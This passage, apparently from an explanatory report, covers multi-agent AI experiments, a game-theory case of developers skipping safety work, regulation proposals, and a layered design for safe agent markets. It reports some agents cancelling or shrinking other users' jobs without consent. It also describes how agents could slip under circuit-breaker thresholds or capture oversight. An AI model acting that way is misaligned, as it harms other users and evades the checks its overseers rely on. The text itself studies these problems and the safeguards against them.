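| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

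The failures had several causes. In the computing task, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the shared orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but often completed the purchase before reading it.

Some agents did better by treating others badly. In the computing task, agents that used OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so a manager who looked only at total output would pick the agents that interfered.

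Simple rules closed much of the gap. In the computing task, groups of four and eight agents outscored the single agent once they had a lead agent with instructions to put valuable work first. At the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95% when it was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on news from relatives and finish the task before ending the call. For the shared orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 agents had failed. When the system blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the block.

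The experiments show that self-interested agents need rules for sharing, even when none of them is misaligned. They do not show that one agent should serve everybody. The researchers gave the single agent every user's request and had no reason to doubt its loyalty, whereas rival companies would be unlikely to trust one agent with all their plans. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that agents from different owners who meet by chance may have no team lead.

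### Rivalry between developers

Companies that build AI systems face a similar problem. Suppose two of them must each decide whether to spend three extra months on safety. If both do, or neither does, they split the market and each earns $10 billion. If only one skips the work, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion. Each company that skips the work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both companies and cost everyone else $1 trillion.

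| | The other is careful | The other skips the work |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $10 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Skips the work | $13.7 billion | $9.6 billion |

Each company expects to earn more by skipping the work, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and earn $9.6 billion instead of $10 billion, while the rest of the world faces an expected loss of $40 billion. A company that holds back alone achieves little. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

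Both companies would gain from an agreement to do the safety work, but, as in a cartel, each could cheat. Either could train a model in secret, and the other might not notice for months. The agreement could also be illegal, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the US government sued the largest car makers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that competing on price would make buildings less safe. A joint safety test would probably carry less legal risk than an agreed release date. A law that bound every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

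Dario Amodei outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems, but it would not narrow a lead, because a company three months behind would still be three months behind if every company had to wait equally long.

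Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made a different proposal that month, The Next Web reported. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. If he is right, companies would compete on whatever the measure left out.

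According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since a $50 million audit would be a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in sales but could ruin a new competitor. However, the plan would also let the government stop Amodei's own company from training a model, which established firms seldom ask for. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models and paying for the audits with public funds. They would also have to act quickly, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

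### Designing a market that checks its members

Rules could also govern the AI agents themselves, and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a set in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents. For example, one agent could find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, so that together they write a financial report that none could write alone. Testing each agent separately would miss what the group could do.

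Their proposal has four layers of protection. The first is the design of the market in which the agents trade, and it contains ten measures:

| Measure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents trade inside a controlled network, and people approve actions that affect the outside world. |
| Incentives | Agents earn more for following safety rules and pay for the costs they impose on others. |
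| Transparency | A tamper-proof log records what each agent did. |
| Circuit breakers | Trading slows or stops when activity becomes dangerous. |
| Identity | Every agent has an identifier that links it to a legal owner. |
| Reputation | Agents need a good record, and deposit money that they lose if they misbehave. |
| Smart contracts | Software releases payment only after checking the work. |
| Roles | Each agent can use only the tools and data that its job requires. |
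| Safe surroundings | Filters remove text that attackers have planted to take control of agents. |
| Limits on growth | Agents that gain ability or computing power too quickly face restrictions. |

The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, which must resist manipulation and accept being switched off. In the third, people and software monitor the whole market for developments such as clusters of agents becoming much more capable together. The fourth consists of laws on liability, insurance, monopolies and international cooperation.

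A safety certificate would let customers tell careful agents from careless ones. If it cost $1 a task and careless agents could not get it, careful agents could charge between $13 and $15 and stay in business. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without a measure like this, the expense of safety checks could drive safer agents out of the market.

The deposits would deter cheating only if inspectors caught it often enough. Suppose an agent has deposited $1,000 and could gain $300 by cheating on a job. Cheating pays if inspectors catch one cheat in five, because the expected loss is $200, but not if they catch one in two, which raises the expected loss to $500. As in Ely and Szentes's model, the result depends on how well people can see what the systems are doing.

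Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. An insulated market is safer but less useful, because agents create most of their value by acting in the real world. People could not approve millions of actions a day. Agents might keep their activity just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker, so the researchers suggest keeping that level secret. They also say that the four layers are robust only if they fail for largely different reasons. This may be hard, since the AI judges that check contracts could share flaws with the agents they judge.

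Gode and Sunder's random traders reached high efficiency because the software prevented them from breaking promises or taking goods without paying. The measures in the table are meant to give AI agents a market with equally firm rules. Those rules would bind only agents that needed to trade there, and an agent that could break into a company's computers would not need the company's permission to trade.

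Trivedi and colleagues also conclude that safety depends on institutions. They argue that developers train AI systems as if the rest of the world would not react to them. For example, booking agents might learn to reserve tables they do not need, restaurants would respond by overbooking, and people would be turned away from half-empty dining rooms. One objection is that a group of AI systems can fail in more ways than a single well-aligned one. They concede that "decentralization alone guarantees nothing", but reply that a single system whose alignment is slightly wrong has no competitor to expose the mistake. They want designers to build in reputation systems and other institutions from the start.

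Somebody has to run these institutions, and whoever controls the register of agents could shut out a competitor's agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the system. Several competing operators would be harder to capture, but agents' owners might then choose the most lenient one. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid competing agencies to rate their securities and could take their business to whichever gave the best ratings.
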